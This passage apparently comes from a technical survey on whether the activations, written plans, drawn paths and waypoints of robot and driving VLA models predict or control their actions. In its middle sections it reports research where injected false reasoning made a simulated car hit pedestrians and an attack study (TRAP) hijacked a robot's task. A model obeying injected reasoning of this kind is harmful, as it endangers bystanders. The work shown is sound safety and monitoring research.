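where d is the count of numbers in the chunk. Random sentences generally moved the drafts furthest, names of other visible objects came next, and names of absent objects moved them least. The gaps tended to widen in the later noise-removal steps. A new instruction therefore reaches the calculation of the action, even in models that go on to pick up the old object.

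D measures the size of a change, not its direction. Suppose the original draft starts with 0.6 forward and 0 sideways. New drafts of 0.5 and 0.1 or 0.7 and −0.1 would both give D = 0.01, though the gripper would veer to opposite sides, so a large D does not show that the arm is turning towards the milk.

The lens also produces drafts in the model's scaled units, so an engineer would need the right normalisation statistics to convert them to millimetres. Jiang and colleagues analysed one successful run per model and warn that the drafts are not calibrated predictions of the robot's actions. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used a different method, the Jacobian lens, to study G0.5's written plans.

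### From a reading to a forecast

Jiang and colleagues' probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the model's activations. But a forecast that the robot would reach for that object would have been right in only about 13% of π0.5's simulated trials and 1% of GR00T's. A second probe identified the scene almost perfectly, and predicting the object that usually goes with that scene would have been right about 87% and 97% of the time, respectively. The activations contained both pieces of information, and only the robot's behaviour showed which one predicted its choice. The better forecast did not need the activations either, because the scene is visible in the camera image.

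Jin and colleagues instead tested whether activations could predict the success of an OpenVLA run. A simple classifier using ordinary activations scored 89% to 98% across the four LIBERO suites, where chance is 50%. A classifier using the autoencoder's features scored 79% to 93% and did worse in every suite. These features are meant to be easier for people to interpret, but they had lost some of the relevant information. Both classifiers used averages over the whole run, so they recognised success only after the fact. The failure detectors described earlier give warnings during a run, but they predict failure, not a particular motion.

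A mathematical account by Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, helps to explain why probes from language models fall short here. Such a probe multiplies the activations by one fixed list of weights. That can be enough to read the present height of a cup, but its height a second from now also depends on what the robot does. Jeong and colleagues therefore let the weights depend on the action:

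ψ(F_u(x)) = ⟨λ(x), γ(u)⟩

Here x is the physical state, u is a possible action chunk, and F_u(x) is the state after the robot executes u. The quantity of interest is ψ, the activations are λ(x), and the weights are γ(u). The angle brackets denote a dot product.

A gripper that starts at position x and moves at speed u for H seconds ends at x + uH. The formula gives this position when the activations are λ = (x, 1) and the weights are γ = (1, uH). Because the second weight depends on u, no fixed weights would work for every speed. If x is 0.10 metres, u is 0.3 metres per second and H is 0.5 seconds, the gripper ends at 0.25 metres.

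Jeong and colleagues prove that, for systems that meet certain mathematical conditions, some set of activations allows such forecasts to any desired accuracy. The proof does not show that training produces those activations. They also report that linear probing and steering performed well compared with more flexible methods in OpenVLA-OFT. They define steering separately from probing, as moving the activations in a direction where going further never lowers the expected outcome. That direction can differ from one state to the next. A successful probe alone does not show how steering would change the robot's actions. They show that linear probing leads to linear steering if the policy has a particular mathematical form, but note that modern VLA policies do not naturally have such a form.

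A forecast of this kind needs the proposed action chunk as an input, but software that has the chunk can already calculate the gripper's path without any activations. Reading π0's activations halfway through its computation would save at most a few tens of milliseconds over waiting for the finished chunk. Activations could be more useful for predicting what the chunk leaves out, such as the object that the robot will pursue over the next several chunks. Srivastava and Aqlan's goal monitor was designed to infer this, but it had no detectable advantage over a monitor without access to the activations.

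## When a policy writes down its plan, do its actions follow it?

Reading a model's activations requires its weights and special tools, and Jiang and colleagues showed that an object's name can be decoded from the activations while the arm reaches for something else. Some VLA models write a few sentences about the task before acting, which are much easier to inspect. A bystander could read "pick up the cup" and stop a robot that should be fetching the bowl. This helps only if the arm then does what the sentences describe.

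### Embodied chain of thought

Language models often solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain of thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted it to robots by training OpenVLA to write six items before its action tokens. For the cup and the plate, they might look like this invented example:

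| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the cup on the plate |
| Plan | Move to the cup, grasp it, move to the plate, release it |
| Subtask | The gripper is empty, so move to the cup |
| Move | Move left and down |
| Gripper | pixel position of the gripper in the image |
| Objects | pixel coordinates of boxes around the cup and the plate |

On a real arm, writing these items raised success by 28 percentage points. The text also helped explain failures, such as a run in which the arm reached for a hammer that the model had labelled as the screwdriver. An operator could also correct the text by interrupting the robot once per run with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit, and the policy continued from the new version. On the hardest tasks, this raised success from 32% to 80%. Generating the text slowed the policy, because the model had to produce about 350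 tokens per step instead of 7.

Zawalski and colleagues warned that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although the two usually agreed in their runs. Their training data would encourage agreement anyway, because software derived each "move" label from the arm's recorded motion and a language model then wrote a plan to fit those labels. A network could learn to produce both the text and the motion from the image without using the text to choose the motion.

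### A plan that matches and a plan that causes

Suppose a robot writes "move left to the cup" and moves left. The plan may have steered the arm, or the image and the instruction may have produced the plan and the motion separately. An operator who changes the plan to "move right to the bowl" will redirect the arm only in the first case. The difference also matters to someone who only reads the plan, because in the second case the arm can move differently from the plan in an unfamiliar scene.

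Better performance does not show that a policy's actions follow its written plan. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained policies on written reasoning but left it out of some examples, then ran the policies without it. In simulation, these policies did about as well as one that wrote out its full reasoning. On a real arm, writing out the full reasoning worked best, but policies that used reasoning only in training still beat one trained without reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from training, and a policy can gain it without writing a plan at run time.

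To test for causation, researchers change the text and keep the image, the instruction and any random numbers the same:

| Change to the plan | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace a word, such as "left" with "right" | whether the action changes in the matching direction |
| Remove the plan | whether the policy needs it |
| Shuffle the words or insert nonsense | whether an effect depends on the meaning |
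| Force the plan for a different task | whether the plan or the instruction decides |
| Reinsert the model's own plan | whether the editing procedure itself disturbs the robot |

### Written reasoning in driving

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to models that write reasoning and then predict a car's path. It compared ORION with NVIDIA's Alpamayo in the CARLA driving simulator. Reinserting a model's own text changed nothing, so the procedure was sound.

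ORION looked better when judged by agreement alone. Its text matched its change of speed along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% on the approach to a stopped car. By then, the car it was driving had already slowed to a very low speed, while its text still called for braking.

Changing the text reversed this ranking. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the predicted path at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres. A string that repeated the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, and a passage about accelerating made the car brake. ORION's text affects its path, but the effect has little to do with what the words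 mean. The text and driving agree because both respond to the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. Text about a pedestrian shortened the path it predicted for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting text about a stopped car that wasn't there, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

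False text in a driving model's plan can make the car hit a pedestrian in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying, in effect, that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the inserted text, it always stopped. Even with the text, it stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Alpamayo had trained on real driving, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar and may have made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper bound.

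Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, used the same link to make Alpamayo 1.5 drive better. They trained a second model, TRUST, to read the camera images and the unfinished reasoning and estimate whether the finished text will be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST multiplies the probability of each of the ten likeliest next tokens by

exp( β (g − ḡ) )

where g is the estimated log-odds of a correct text after that token, ḡ is the average of g over the ten, and β sets the strength. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

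The evidence for that improvement is weaker than it looks. Karnik and colleagues defined "difficult" drives as those in which the unaided policy had strayed furthest from the correct path, and choosing drives this way makes any alternative look good. Over all 888 drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which is not statistically significant. The percentages imply that collisions in the other 588 drives rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

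### Opposite results from one robot policy

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that writes new reasoning before every ten-step chunk. Descriptions of whether the gripper held an object went from 69% to 90% correct, and choices of the next action went from 69% to 86% correct. Task success did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 simulated runs. The corrections changed the outcome of 145 runs, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

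The researchers then replaced the reasoning in 100 runs and left the instruction intact.

| Reasoning given to the policy | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Nonsense | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the gripper's behaviour suggests why. When the policy's text included an intention to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way during the next chunk in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15%, and barely moved in 76%. Some of this stillness is consistent with the text, since an arm can spend several chunks reaching for a cup before its fingers close. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

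In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect in the same policy. They renamed the objects in the instruction, the reasoning, or both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes per condition on LIBERO-Goal.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the policy's own | 97.3% |
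| Correct | wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | the policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. The image fits every task in the suite, so it could not have supplied the missing goal. Success was still 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the gap would be 5 to 15 points.

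The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most of Trinh and colleagues' gain came when the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning named the right object, a situation Karnik and colleagues did not test. When the instruction was correct, wrong reasoning lowered success by 19 points on LIBERO-Goal in an earlier run, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three suites, where the scene or a shared goal determines more of the task. The average drop across the four suites was about 8 points, and Karnik and colleagues' test of 100 runs could rule out only effects larger than about 10 points.

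The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues changed every object name, often to something absent from the scene, and this did more damage than six other kinds of corruption they tried. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its text mainly to identify the task's object. Correcting "bowl" to "cup" might therefore work, but an operator has little reason to expect that correcting "release" to "grasp" will close the gripper.

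Other policies may depend more heavily on their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an attack study, TRAP, in which a policy called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never carried out the instructed task.

### Galaxea G0.5 writes "left" and reaches right

G0.5 writes plans such as "Subtask: reach for the door handle with the right gripper" in the same stream as its arm and action tokens, which should make it one of the architectures most likely to tie words to motion. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tested whether changing the model's internal representation of the words also changes which arm moves.

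Palnitkar and Kurdydyk used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations will make more likely later in the output. To build it, researchers measure how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, and average this over many sample texts. This gives each word a direction in the activations. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk then swapped the activations' components along the "left" and "right" directions, in both the instruction and the plan.

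The test used 75 recorded observations in which the instruction named one hand. In 35 of them, G0.5 produced a clear reach, meaning that a joint of one arm moved more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), and it always used the arm named in the instruction. The swap changed the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one (88%), but it did not move the reach to the other arm in any of the 35 cases. Rewriting the instruction itself changed fewer plans (30 of 51) but moved the reach to the other arm in 10 of the 35 cases.

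The 88% and the zero come from different sets of observations, since some plans named no side and some were not followed by a reach. In 17 cases, an arm had originally reached and the swap changed the side named in the plan. After the swap, the original arm still reached in 8 of these cases and neither arm reached in the other 9. Anyone using the edited plan to predict which arm would reach would have been wrong in all 17 cases.

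Palnitkar and Kurdydyk next wrote the plan's side words and arm tokens in place of the model, then had it generate the action tokens. This also had little effect until they replaced part of the model's memory of the instruction. G0.5 has two kinds of memory. Its 6 attention layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token and draw on the relevant ones. Its 18 recurrent layers compress everything so far into a fixed-size running summary.

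| Change | Reaches with the other arm, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Force the plan's side words | 2 |
| Force the side words and arm tokens | 3 |
| Also use attention memory from an instruction naming the other hand | 6 |
| Also use recurrent memory from an instruction naming the "free" hand | 10 |
| Also use recurrent memory from an instruction naming the "bare" hand | 12 |
| Also use recurrent memory from an instruction naming the other hand | 21 |

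The last row shows the 60% result from the paper's summary. About half of that effect appeared even with a neutral instruction, so part of it probably comes from removing the memory of the original hand. Memory of the other hand added to the effect, producing more reaches and moving the arm further.

To trace the two outputs through the network, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk ran the model with "left" in the instruction and again with "right". They then copied the output of selected layers from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference between the runs this reproduced.

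| Layers copied | Change in the plan's side word | Change in the action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 15 alone | 44% | −1% |
| All 6 attention layers | 84% | 37% |
| All 18 recurrent layers | 47% | 100% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because the layers influence each other. Attention carries most of the effect on the words, while the recurrent memory carries most of the effect on the actions. The token that names the arm depends on both. In a separate sample of 221 recordings, the memory of six randomly chosen recurrent layers carried 33% of the change in the action tokens, compared with 10% for the six attention layers, so the larger number of recurrent layers does not explain the split.

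Qwen3.5-2B-Base, the language model from which G0.5 was probably built, usually followed its written plan in a text task. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk had it write a plan to move a marker left or right, then a series of digits giving the marker's positions. When they forced the plan to the wrong side, the digits followed it in 192 of 200 cases. G0.5's reach followed forced plan words in 2 of 35. Robot training may have made G0.5's actions stop following its written plans, but the comparison cannot show this because the two models performed different tasks. G0.5 can no longer do the text task.

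The study covers one model and 35 reaches, and the motions are decoded action chunks that no robot carried out. Larger edits might have moved the arm, and the researchers chose their statistical comparisons after exploring the same data. They also tested whether editing the plan controls the model's actions, not whether reading it predicts them. In the 221 recordings, the arm token never contradicted the plan when the model received the original instruction. It did in 15 runs, all after the researchers changed the hand in the instruction. G0.5's plan may therefore be a good predictor of its actions in familiar conditions, even though editing the plan is not a good way to control them.

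### Checking every step of the reasoning

A plan can agree with the motion and still rest on a false description of the scene. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore check five links in a driving model's output: whether the scene description fits the image, whether the reason for a manoeuvre fits the description, whether the manoeuvre fits the reason, and whether the predicted path fits both the manoeuvre and the reason. The output passes only if all five links hold:

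F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the link is consistent and 0 otherwise. The test is strict, since only 59% of outputs would pass if each link were independently consistent 90% of the time.

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate each R and used its scores as a reward when training a driving policy. On German roads that were not in the training data, 61.4% of outputs passed, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for an accurate path, though the error in the predicted path was about 4% larger. Even after this training, the written manoeuvre fitted the stated reason in 97% of outputs, while the predicted path fitted that reason in only 71%.

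Google's Gemini model supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. In a test on 66 images with added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, Pinocchio's text and path were both appropriate responses in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two images.

Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge, a policy whose actions follow from its reasoning must pass such checks. But a policy can pass all five and still compute its path some other way, as ORION's high agreement illustrates, and only an intervention can rule that out.

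### Choosing an action that fits the plan

An engineer can also leave the policy as it is and reject actions that do not fit its plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built a system called SEAL on a version of π0 that writes subtasks. After the model writes "pick up the soup", SEAL proceeds in three steps:

1. The policy generates ten candidate action sequences, each lasting until it would next write a plan.
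2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the starting image and the predicted final image with the plan and answers yes or no. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL relies on the randomness of flow matching. If one starting noise leads the arm to the cream cheese, another may lead it to the soup. On familiar LIBERO tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it beat the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points. With a changed camera position and background, it reached only 45%, still 17 points ahead of the next-best method.

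Checking ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, almost five times as long as π0 needs to generate one chunk. The reliance on a simulator is a larger limitation. Wu and colleagues predicted outcomes with copies of the simulation they tested the robot in, so the predictions were nearly perfect. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could lead the system to approve a bad action. GPT-4o also makes mistakes about fine contact between the gripper and an object. It receives only the predicted final image, so it could approve a sequence that puts the soup in the basket after brushing against someone's hand.

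SEAL matches actions to the plan even when the plan is wrong, so if the plan names the wrong cup, the check favours actions that pick up that cup. It also cannot help if all ten candidates fail. *RoboThink* (2026) addresses some of these cases with a separate reasoning model that monitors the robot and estimates how its execution has drifted from the plan. The policy learns to use this feedback during training. Correcting the instruction alone is not enough once the robot has started on the wrong task, because the policy can follow the new instruction only from states that resemble its training data.

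## Can waypoints and drawn paths make actions readable?

A written plan such as "move left to the cup" leaves out how far, how high and how fast, so a reader can't tell whether the gripper will clear a bottle on the way, even if the arm follows the plan. Some systems therefore output a path, either as a line across the camera image or as a few positions in metres, and a second component turns it into commands. A bystander can see whether the line ends at the cup or at the hand beside it, and software can compare positions in metres with the edge of a permitted area.

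RT-Trajectory (2023) trained a robot policy to follow a rough sketch of the gripper's motion. In HAMSTER (2025), a vision-language model draws the path on the image, and a separate policy generates actions from it. The vision-language model never outputs robot commands, so it can also learn from images that have nothing to do with robots. In *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot learning from video, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues find that visible targets like these make a system more transparent. They also warn that errors in perceiving the scene, or in turning the target into motion, can dominate what the robot does.

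### MolmoAct draws a line before it acts

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, describe an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that generates three kinds of tokens in a fixed order:

1. It writes 100 depth tokens, which together encode a coarse map of how far each part of the scene is from the camera.
2. It writes a path of one to five points in the image. The first point is the gripper's present position, and the last is where the gripper should be when the task ends.
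3. It writes action tokens, with 256 bins per coordinate as in OpenVLA.

In symbols, with d for the depth tokens, τ for the path, a for the action, I for the image and ℓ for the instruction:

p(d, τ, a | I, ℓ) = p(d | I, ℓ) × p(τ | I, ℓ, d) × p(a | I, ℓ, d, τ)

The last factor lets the action depend on the path but doesn't require it to, because the image and the instruction are still available.

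The path gives a longer preview than the commands because it runs to the end of the task, whereas the fine-tuned model's action chunks cover eight steps. To make the training labels, Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark the gripper's position in every frame of a recording, then connected the points.

A person can also draw a line, which software paints onto the camera image. The model then predicts actions from this altered image without first generating depth or path tokens. Lee and colleagues trained the model for this on millions of images that already had the gripper's true path painted on them.

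One test of the drawn lines used a clean bowl and a dirty bowl on a table. The instruction was "pick up the bowl," which could mean either bowl. The model chose one, and a person then tried to redirect the arm to the other.

| Model | Method of redirection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | drawn line | 75% |
| MolmoAct | new instruction | about 42% |
| π0-FAST | new instruction | about 13% |

The two lower figures are calculated from the differences of 33 and 29 points that Lee and colleagues report. The evidence is thin because each model had only 15 trials on a single task and was scored on its progress through that task. The comparison also somewhat favours the drawn line, because the model had seen that format many times, while the new instructions were written by ten participants and had to differ from the wording used in training.

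Lee and colleagues call the model's own paths editable, but in this experiment the user's line bypassed the path tokens instead of editing them. To test whether those tokens steer the arm, a researcher would have to change them without changing the image, as in the tests of written plans. In another comparison, people preferred MolmoAct's lines to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and HAMSTER in more than 1,000 votes. The votes show that the lines look right to people, but they don't show whether an arm follows them.

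The model's successor has moved away from drawn paths. In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that writing out hundreds of intermediate tokens made such models too slow for responsive control. Their reasoning variant goes straight from depth tokens to actions, and it regenerates depth tokens only for the parts of the image that have changed. A person can still decode these tokens into a depth map of the scene, but the map doesn't show where the arm will go.

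### What a line on the image leaves open

A point in an image fixes a direction from the camera but not a distance. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *3D HAMSTER*, convert a pixel (u, v) with depth d into a position in metres using

p = d · K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ

where K is a matrix that holds the camera's focal length and image centre. Take a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and a horizontal line 120 pixels long. If the gripper is 0.6 metres from the camera, the line stands for 12 centimetres of movement. At 1.2 metres it stands for 24. The line has no timing either, so the gripper could take half a second or five seconds. And where the line crosses a bottle in the picture, the gripper might pass in front of the bottle, pass behind it or knock it over.

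The missing depth also misplaces the robot's path. HAMSTER's policy works in three dimensions, so software gives each point on the line the depth of whatever surface lies behind it. Hwang and colleagues call this a graffiti effect because a path meant to pass above the table ends up painted onto the table and the objects on it. They trained a planner to predict each point's depth instead, and compared three versions of one policy on 11 simulated tasks.

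| Guidance | Success in unaltered scenes | Average with altered scenes included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| 2D path | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| 3D path | 62.9% | 44.8% |

In unaltered scenes, the 2D path was worse than no path. On a real arm, 3D guidance scored higher than 2D guidance at pressing buttons (80% vs. 60%), pouring (68% vs. 45%) and moving objects (62% vs. 46%).

The predicted 3D points are still rough. In 148 recorded episodes, the grasping and placing points were both within 5 centimetres of the demonstrator's in 42% of cases, and within 10 centimetres in 66%. A clearance check would still be valid if the arm went exactly to the predicted waypoint, even an inaccurate one. But Hwang and colleagues use a policy that also receives the scene's geometry so that it can correct such errors and still reach the cup, and the arm then takes a path that nobody checked.

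### Waypoints in metres, with and without a learned executor

*GAE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most directly relevant comparison, between two ways of following a predicted path. Its vision-language model predicts a few 3D waypoints and a final gripper pose, all relative to the camera. Software converts these to the robot's coordinates and joins them with a smooth curve. One version follows the curve by inverse kinematics, the standard calculation of the joint angles that put a gripper in a given pose. The other passes points from the curve to a learned action expert, which also receives the shapes but not the colours of nearby surfaces and outputs eight commands at a time.

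On ten real tasks with objects in familiar positions, inverse kinematics succeeded 43% of the time on average and the learned expert 72%. Depth noise of up to 10 centimetres in simulation widened the relative gap, with inverse kinematics succeeding in 11% of runs and the expert in 33%. Liu and colleagues explain that plain inverse kinematics ignores obstacles and reproduces every mistake in the waypoints. Because it follows the waypoints so closely, its motion is also easy to check in advance. The expert succeeds more often at least partly because it can depart from the curve.

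Both versions depend on calibration, the record of where the camera is and which way it points. If the recorded direction is off by two degrees, a waypoint one metre from the camera shifts by about 3.5 centimetres. Bumping the camera stand can therefore invalidate a clearance check even if the software hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues also update the waypoints during the motion and join the old path to the new one with a short curve, which a checker would have to test too.

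### Adding a duration

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines each waypoint by a target configuration of the robot, an open or closed gripper, and the number of control steps allowed to get there. A waypoint with zero control steps marks the end of the plan.

Here is an invented plan at LIBERO's rate of 20 commands a second, with positions in metres from the robot's base:

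| | x | y | z | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.20 | |
| Waypoint | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 24 steps |

The gripper has to cover 0.24 metres in 1.2 seconds, an average of 0.20 metres per second. Suppose a tall bottle with a radius of 4 centimetres stands at x = 0.55 and y = 0, and the gripper extends 5 centimetres from its centre. A straight path passes 15 centimetres from the bottle's axis, which leaves a clearance of 15 − 4 − 5 = 6 centimetres. In the image from a camera 1.2 metres directly above the gripper, the same movement is the 120-pixel line from the earlier example. Nobody could calculate the average speed or the clearance from that line.

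The average speed is below the standard's reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, but the peak may exceed it. A gripper that speeds up smoothly from rest and slows smoothly to a stop typically reaches 1.5 times its average speed halfway through the motion. Here, that peak would be 0.30 metres per second.

Xie and colleagues express the target for their real two-armed robot as 14 joint angles. Software can use these angles to calculate the position of every part of both arms, including the elbows.

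### Commands as smooth curves

An engineer could calculate the peak speed exactly if the model output a curve. Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*, divide each action chunk into two segments and describe each by its value p and its rate of change v at the start (s) and the end (e). With u running from 0 to 1 along the segment, the curve is

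a(u) = (2u³ − 3u² + 1) p_s + (u³ − 2u² + u) v_s + (3u² − 2u³) p_e + (u³ − u²) v_e

Eight numbers per coordinate replace the 50 in one of their real-robot chunks. For the movement past the bottle, with v_s = v_e = 0, the formula gives the same peak speed of 0.30 metres per second and a constant jerk of about 1.7 metres per second cubed.

The curve represents whatever quantity the commands specify. In LIBERO, the commands are changes in position, so p is effectively a speed, and software has to add up the changes to find out where the gripper goes. The curve does not include the command that opens or closes the gripper.

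Lv and colleagues built three versions, and the one that performed best does not output a curve.

| Version | What the robot receives | LIBERO | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, for comparison | decoded FAST tokens | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| Curve as tokens | the curve | 95.4% | 61.7% |
| π0.5, for comparison | ordinary commands | 95.9% | 63.4% |
| Curve plus corrections | the curve with a separate correction at every step | 97.7% | 81.7% |
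| Curve in training only | ordinary commands | 98.7% | 90.0% |

In the last version, an extra part of the network learns to predict the curve during training, and Lv and colleagues remove it before the robot runs. The robot moves more smoothly and succeeds more often, but its output is only as readable as π0.5's. In the version with corrections, someone who checked only the curve would miss part of every command.

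The formats differ in what software can check before the robot moves:

| Output | Position | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the image | only its place in the picture | no | no |
| 3D waypoints | yes, if the camera is calibrated | no | for the gripper, assuming a route between waypoints |
| Waypoints with durations | yes | average for each segment | as above, and for the whole arm at each waypoint if the targets are joint angles |
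| Curve as tokens | yes, after adding up any changes | at every moment of the chunk | for the gripper, throughout the chunk |

Every entry for waypoints assumes that the arm will go where the plan puts it.

### Does the arm go to the waypoint?

Xie and colleagues tested that assumption on a system they adapted from π0.5. A vision-language model writes up to seven waypoints, and a flow-matching action expert turns each one into commands. The expert also has access to the camera images and the instruction. To find out whether it uses the waypoint, the researchers replaced every target position with the arm's position at the start of that segment, so that the plan amounted to staying still. They then measured the effect on the actions, with the images, instruction and starting noise unchanged:

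S = (typical change in the actions when the target is erased) / (typical change when only the starting noise is new)

They also measured how much task success fell when they erased the targets throughout a run. These are the results on LIBERO-Long:

| How the expert receives the target | S | Success with the real plan | Loss when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 91.0% | none |
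| Added directly to every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Added to every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

With the ordinary design, the robot did just as well when its plan was to stay in place. The expert did respond to other inputs, and swapping the main camera image changed its actions by 281% on the same scale. Xie and colleagues point out that the expert can ignore the waypoint when each training scene has only one endpoint, much as models can ignore an object's name in a familiar scene. If an operator checking clearances moved the waypoint away from the bottle, the arm would probably still take its old route.

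Forcing the expert to depend on the target did not work either. In a demonstration, the displacement to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the actions that the expert has to predict. When the target reached every layer directly, the expert learned to split the displacement into steps, and its response to a changed image fell to about a quarter of its previous level. The version that limits the target's influence adds noise to the target during training, hides it 15% of the time, and lets the direct route act mainly in the early steps of flow matching, which set the rough direction. This version had the best success rate, but the robot still completed about 89% of its tasks with the targets erased, so the waypoints guide its actions more than they determine them.

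As with G0.5's written plans, an unedited plan may still be a good forecast. Judging that requires the distance in centimetres between the planned path and the one the arm takes, which neither of the two measures gives.

An engineer who wants a guarantee could compare each finished action chunk with the path and reject any chunk that strays too far. In the bottle example, letting the gripper stray up to 3 centimetres from the line would reduce the guaranteed clearance from 6 centimetres to 3, provided the arm tracks its commands accurately. A safety filter could enforce the same limit. But a tighter limit makes the system behave more like plain inverse kinematics, which had the lower success rate in Liu and colleagues' tests.

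### The delay that planning adds

Writing a plan takes time. When Xie and colleagues had their model write waypoints one number at a time, a LIBERO plan of seven waypoints needed 57 passes through the large network. On the real robot, each request took 1,266 milliseconds, including 1,094 for planning, and produced about half a second of motion. The arms moved only 29% of the time.

They then had the network output a complete waypoint in each pass, which cut the maximum to 8 passes and planning time to 125 milliseconds. The arms now moved 66% of the time. Success on the real robot hardly changed. The slow planner succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the fast one in 46, and the fast one with the stronger link to the waypoints in 51.

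Xie and colleagues' robot replans so often that people have little to approve. It requests a new plan as soon as it has executed the first segment, which typically lasts 0.4 seconds, so it never carries out the later waypoints of the old plan as written. That is enough time for software to check the segment, but not for a person to. The end marker is also unreliable. On recorded data, the slow planner never produced one. The fast planner detected 61% of the true endings, and 15% of its markers were false alarms.

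### Force, grip and fingers

*HAMSTER* acknowledges that a 2D path cannot convey force or rotation. Rotation matters in pouring, where the cup may hardly move across the image while it tilts. Waypoints that include the gripper's orientation convey rotation, at least at the waypoints themselves.

Force is harder to add, because a cloth wiping a table follows the same path whether the arm presses with 5 newtons or 50. Xie and colleagues' plans record the gripper only as open or closed, so holding an egg and holding a hammer get the same entry. A wrist path also leaves out most of what a many-fingered hand does, since the fingers can turn a screwdriver or pull a trigger while the wrist stays still.

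## Can named moves, written numbers or program code replace learned action outputs?

A learned network that follows the waypoints can depart from them, so engineers can remove that network. The model then outputs a command with a fixed, published meaning, such as "move 2 centimetres left", and an ordinary program executes it the same way every time. General-purpose vision-language models can write such commands without training on robots, so people can connect a commercial chatbot to a robot arm.

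The idea has two forerunners. In Code as Policies (2022), a language model wrote a short program for each task, which processed the output of perception software and called ready-made control functions (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, *VLMs are Native Action Models*, 2026). In RT-H (2024), the model wrote a phrase such as "move arm forward" before each action. A person could correct the phrase, but a learned network still turned it into motion, so the phrase did not stand for a fixed distance.

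### Nine words and an interpreter

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, give the model nine words to choose from: MV_FWD, MV_BACK, MV_LEFT, MV_RIGHT, MV_UP, MV_DOWN, GRASP, RELEASE and DONE. For tasks that need rotation they add further words, each of which turns the gripper by 15 degrees. A program called the interpreter converts a movement word into a new target position:

x′ = Π(x + σ R d)

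Here x is the current target, d is the direction that the word stands for, R converts this direction to the robot's axes, and σ is the step length. Π applies the limits on the workspace and on the size of a step. Suppose the target is 0.20 metres above the robot's base and the step is 2 centimetres. MV_DOWN lowers the target to 0.18 metres. If an engineer has set a minimum height of 0.19 metres, the interpreter blocks the move before the arm starts. Each type of arm needs its own interpreter, but they all use the same words.

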